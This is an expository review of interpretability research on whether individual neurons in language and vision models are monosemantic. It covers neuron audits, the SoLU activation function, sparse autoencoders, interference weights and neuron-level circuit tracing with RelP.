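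Cammarata's figure of 90 percent comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this type of model multiplies two numbers computed from its input, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate unit, called a pole. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

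The standard for counting a neuron as having one job is fairly generous, since it allows "small related offshoots". One neuron fires for Donald Trump, and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another fires for the Titanic, and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A stricter judge might count several concepts in each. Cammarata says the percentage changes with such decisions and not much depends on it, but kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures at strong activations.

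Some apparent second functions of neurons were artifacts of the tools used to study them. The Titanic neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The tool didn't detect this pattern because it only used the text before that word.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes polysemanticity look less common. If 10 percent of poles lack a single main function, then between 10 and 20 percent of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two of them belong to the same neuron. A neuron whose positive pole responds to cricket and whose negative pole responds to tax law would count as two poles with a single main function each, although the neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition. Such a neuron is easier to interpret than an ordinary mixture, because the sign of the activation shows which meaning applies, so a researcher can treat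 it as two units.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into what they call modes, based on which earlier components made the neuron fire and how later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach relies less on researchers' judgment about which topics belong together, but they still have to decide how different two computations must be to count as separate modes.

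### Which data the researchers use

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another. An explanation of a neuron can therefore depend heavily on the choice of text. Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from interpreting individual neurons.

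It also bears on the most striking result from Tigges and colleagues. They had AI agents describe each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison. For the neuron that fires for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, a description that lists all four could do well because much random text contains none of them. A high score therefore shows that the description is useful, but the neuron may still be polysemantic. A harder test would use near misses, such as Japanese text for a neuron that supposedly detects Korean.

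Two of their other tests are more demanding. In one, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token where it fired strongly. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. In the other, new text written from the description alone excited neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a badly mistaken idea of what excites a neuron most, but the test is weaker evidence about what else excites it.

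testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which documents the researchers had used. People want to understand models partly in order to predict bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. testingthewaters proposed trying nonsense, strings known to make models behave oddly, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis. Another suggestion was sequences whose rule the model has to work out from the prompt itself. These tests could go either way, but a neuron with one meaning in ordinary prose might well turn out to have others.

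In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron only runs on the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so an expert that receives mostly computer code will contain neurons that seem to specialise in code. inneratom-ai checked this in two such models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar, which suggests that routing can't explain everything.

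### What a neuron adds to the output

Geva and colleagues call the incoming weights of an MLP neuron in a transformer its key, and the outgoing weights its value. The key determines what makes the neuron fire. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron multiplies its value, a fixed list of numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Whatever made it fire, it can only push the stream forwards or backwards along one line. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things could therefore still do one job, if the same push is appropriate for all of them.

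In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output lists and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases. Because this figure is a share of cases, it doesn't measure how many neurons ever mix concepts. In principle, every neuron could do so occasionally.

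One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the prompts would call the neuron polysemantic, since passwords and Gospels are unrelated, but someone who looked at the output would see it do the same thing both times.

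It is debatable whether "John" is one concept, because the program and the evangelist share only a name. The neuron is in layer 28 of 32, where the model's remaining task is largely to choose the next word, so the name may be all that matters. In an early layer, it would matter more which John the text was about, and a researcher who interpreted the neuron simply as "John" could misunderstand what later layers do with it.

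Bricken and colleagues had also tested outputs, using a test that this neuron would probably fail. They gave a language model a description of what makes a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature fire, and asked whether it would make particular words more likely to come next. Guessing would have been right half the time. The model was right 58 percent of the time for neurons and 74 percent for features. A low score can mean either that a neuron's output is a jumble or that the output is clear but the description of the input doesn't predict it. Following a circuit through a neuron requires understanding both its input and its output.

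### Comparing 2023 with 2026

Cammarata contrasts the new estimate with the median score of 0 from Bricken and colleagues, and with the results of an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. In that project, which Bills and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A model then predicted the activations from the explanation alone. Of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203, or 1.7 percent, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations.

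The 1.7 and 90 percent figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share of clean neurons rose. The 1.7 percent counts only neurons with an explanation good enough to predict how strongly they fire, so a neuron with one meaning would be left out if GPT-4 described it badly. The 90 percent comes from judging whether a pole's activations belong together, which doesn't require numerical predictions. The 95 percent from Tigges and colleagues concerns only whether a neuron fires in a passage. The score of 0 came from a rater who gave weak activations as much weight as strong ones, in a model with 512 neurons.

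The networks and the tools changed together, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. Running the 2026 agents on GPT-2 would help separate the two effects, as would blindly rating Qwen3-32B with the 2023 rubric.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but their results also conflict. Bricken and colleagues found the features of a sparse autoencoder much more interpretable than neurons. Two years later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported only a small difference. Cammarata's 90 percent figure does not yet have support from such a comparison, and inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to test it.

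## The first proposed remedies and what became of them

Olah and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. One was to "unfold" a trained network, rewriting it so that each polysemantic neuron becomes several pure features. The other was to train networks that have no such neurons. They had no method for either. They pointed out that research on disentangled representations studies essentially the same problem, but that it mostly dealt with features people already knew about.

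### Training networks with cleaner neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried the training approach on language models. They changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its activation. ReLU treats each neuron separately, but their function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of totals for the layer. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every neuron gets a share between 0 and 1. SoLU then multiplies each total by that neuron's share.

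| Totals | Shares | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. But a feature on a single neuron, like the first, keeps almost all its strength, while a feature spread equally over four neurons, like the second, loses three quarters. Training should therefore favour features that line up with single neurons.

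SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With it, every model performed like an ordinary model within 5 percent of its size.

Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, usually reading 20 passages that made it fire strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35 percent without it. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42 percent with SoLU and 33 percent without. Since only 60 neurons were tested from each model, a gap that small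 could be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that SoLU had hidden some features. Layer normalization gives the same result if every number in its input is shrunk by the same factor. It can therefore restore a feature that SoLU has shrunk, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time. Superposition could then continue in small activations that researchers overlook. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after layer normalization than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, but the difference was large.

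The researchers saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once features could share neurons again. But they had added layer normalization because it might make training easier, and it may have helped for that reason too. They later became more pessimistic about their test because it ignores weak activations, which is a particular problem in a model designed to make the strong activations clean.

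Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemanticity by training models with sparse activations, but eventually gave up. Even in models where only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

They explained why using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts correctly when A is present but otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it produces a polysemantic neuron.

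This example still depends on a shortage of neurons. Three neurons, at most one of which can fire, would give the layer four possible states, one for each feature, and the loss could fall to zero. But Bricken and colleagues think language models represent more features than they have neurons, and they concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. A change that made most neurons monosemantic could still be useful. The last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is almost entirely interpretable, which suggests that architecture can make a large difference.

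Other researchers have continued to design networks for interpretability. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers in which most weights are zero. These models have small, readable circuits but are less capable than ordinary transformers. Drori repeated the experiment and found that the circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP block with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a gating network selects a tiny fraction of these neurons, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected neurons' outputs. In tests with models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than standard designs for the same amount of computation.

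The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model that Schug trained on children's stories. The neurons it used for "dog" resembled those it used for other animals, and the neurons for one character's name resembled those for other names. The closest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection. Schug interpreted combinations of neurons, so these results don't show whether each neuron has one meaning.

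### Unfolding a layer with a sparse autoencoder

Unfolding has attracted much more work, most of it with sparse autoencoders. For each token, a sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations in a layer, *x*, and tries to rebuild it from a few features:

1. The encoder calculates how active each feature is: *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ). *W*ₑ has a row of weights for each feature, and *b* and *b*ₑ are constant offsets.
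2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds the results: *x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Each direction *d* has length 1.
3. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for activity. Researchers choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty.

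The triangle of features A, B and C in two neurons shows why the penalty is necessary. When only A is active, the activations are 1 and 0. The autoencoder could describe this as A at strength 1, or as A at 1.5 with B and C at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate A. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when A has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1.

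Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations from their model's 512 neurons. Researchers have to choose the number of features. Bricken and colleagues tried numbers from 512 to 131,072 but mostly studied a set of 4,096. They avoided some more powerful algorithms because those might find features that the model itself can't use.

This method keeps the claim that features are directions but drops neurons as the basic unit. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description. In their blind ratings, the features were far easier to interpret than the neurons.

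In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 3b of the network that *Zoom In* had studied. The layer's known curve detectors left gaps, since no neuron responded to curves at certain angles. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on artificial drawings of curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. This supports the idea that features are directions, because the network represented these curves without giving each one its own neuron.

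Gorton also examined neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the feature for both curves became weaker and the separate ones became stronger. But an autoencoder works on the whole layer, where other neurons may already distinguish the two curves, so the split doesn't prove that this neuron by itself combines two features. Gorton presented these results as examples and didn't test systematically how common they are. They cover only the early layers, so they don't settle what 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, detects.

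### Doubts about the learned features

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations, so a model performs worse when the reconstruction replaces them. Researchers often compare this damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero, which can understate how much performance is lost. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 with the reconstruction and to 4.0 with zeros. The reconstruction does only 5 percent as much damage as the zeros. But in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, a change of about 0.01 in loss was equivalent to a change of roughly 5 percent in model size. At that rate, an increase of 0.1 is like making the model about 40 percent smaller.

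This also affects circuits, because they have to account for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers can include it in the circuit as an error term, but they can't interpret it. Arora and colleagues add that learned features can themselves be polysemantic.

Good scores don't guarantee that the features reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. To score each feature, a language model wrote an explanation of it, then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. In many cases, both these scores and standard measures of reconstruction were similar to those for trained models. The explanation scores were close to chance in a control where every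 word got a new random representation each time it appeared.

A random network can still pass on information about which word it has received, and a feature that fires for one word is easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. Features in the random models remained tied to one or a few words. The trained features may therefore be real, but these scores don't show whether they are. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

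Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raised a more basic problem with the idea that features are directions. Researchers can often steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations. If a direction represents a feature, adding more of it should make the feature stronger. Hewitt found a direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on the amount added. In another experiment, two directions each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

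This looks like polysemanticity in a direction instead of a neuron. A sparse autoencoder represents a feature as a direction and a strength, on the assumption that the strength doesn't change what the direction means. Hewitt's experiments show that this assumption can fail.

One objection is that Hewitt found these directions by optimization, and a model might never produce them in normal use. Hewitt answers that directions from sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and that optimized directions steer the model better. Hewitt also asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that avoids the counterexamples. It would help to check whether the model's activations on ordinary text ever move along these directions at the strengths Hewitt used.

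Hewitt's results are compatible with the claim in *Zoom In*, which doesn't require every direction to represent one feature. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may have consistent meanings. But given these results, researchers can't assume that a direction has a consistent meaning just because it steers a model successfully.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering directions and sparse autoencoders isolate the same concepts. If a steering direction and an autoencoder feature both represent a concept, that feature should appear when the autoencoder breaks down the direction. Across 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. At least one of the two methods must usually fail to isolate the concept, but this test can't show which.

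### When the features are clear but the weights are not

Clean features aren't enough to make a transformer's weights readable, because the features overlap in the residual stream. This overlap creates interference weights, which connect features that have no useful relationship. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as a central issue for understanding circuits beyond a single example.

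Turner and colleagues found a clear case in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When the model has read ACETYLCHOLINE up to "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, although other parts of the model usually cancel it. The weight connects two tokens, whose meanings are already known, so a better method for finding features wouldn't remove it.

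They rewrote the whole model as connections between tokens, positions, attention heads and 4,096 learned features, which gave about 331 million weights. They then estimated how much each weight affected the predictions. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15 percent still came to about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model had.

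A more hopeful estimate, based on a sample, was that 2.4 percent of the weights provided 90 percent of the total benefit, which would still leave about 8 million weights to interpret. Turner and colleagues think further progress will probably require a better set of features, because better ways to select weights from the current set are unlikely to help much.

### Tracing circuits through neurons again

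Researchers can avoid much of the interference by explaining one prediction at a time, since they can ignore connections from inactive features. Arora and colleagues did this with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One test was whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, it should score "are" higher than "is". They measured this as the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

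Their method, RelP, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the preference. It starts with the gradient, which shows how much the preference would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Gradients can mislead for larger changes, because a neuron's effect may depend on how active it already is. RelP therefore holds some quantities fixed while it calculates the gradient. For example, Llama's activation function multiplies a number by a factor that depends on that number, and RelP treats the factor as constant. It does the same with attention, which controls how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

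RelP then multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations in two sentences, here "The parents" and "The parent". If the neuron's activation is 3 in one and 1 in the other, and the gradient is 0.4, its contribution is 0.8.

To test the scores, Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest contributions and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole preference, though this count includes a neuron more than once if it matters at several positions in the sentence. When they instead set only those neurons to their averages, the preference almost disappeared.

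Neurons had probably looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers measured the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs. With RelP, the neuron circuits were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and they needed no error term.

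Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the group for the idea of a state did not alter the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

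These are good tests of what the neurons do, but the simple account leaves out most of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, since it took about 100,000 of them to preserve just over 80 percent of the preference in the verb tests. Because RelP holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

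A small circuit can also contain polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to Texas and to tax law, a question about Dallas will probably involve only Texas. Two neurons with five meanings each have 25 possible connections between their meanings, and perhaps only one matters for a given prompt. Tracing one prompt at a time makes polysemanticity less of a problem, but it doesn't show what the same weights do on other prompts.

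Some researchers now have less need for a complete account. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking models down fully into interpretable components, but now gives more priority to work that could help with AI safety within 18 months. Neurons may be good enough for some of this work. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did.
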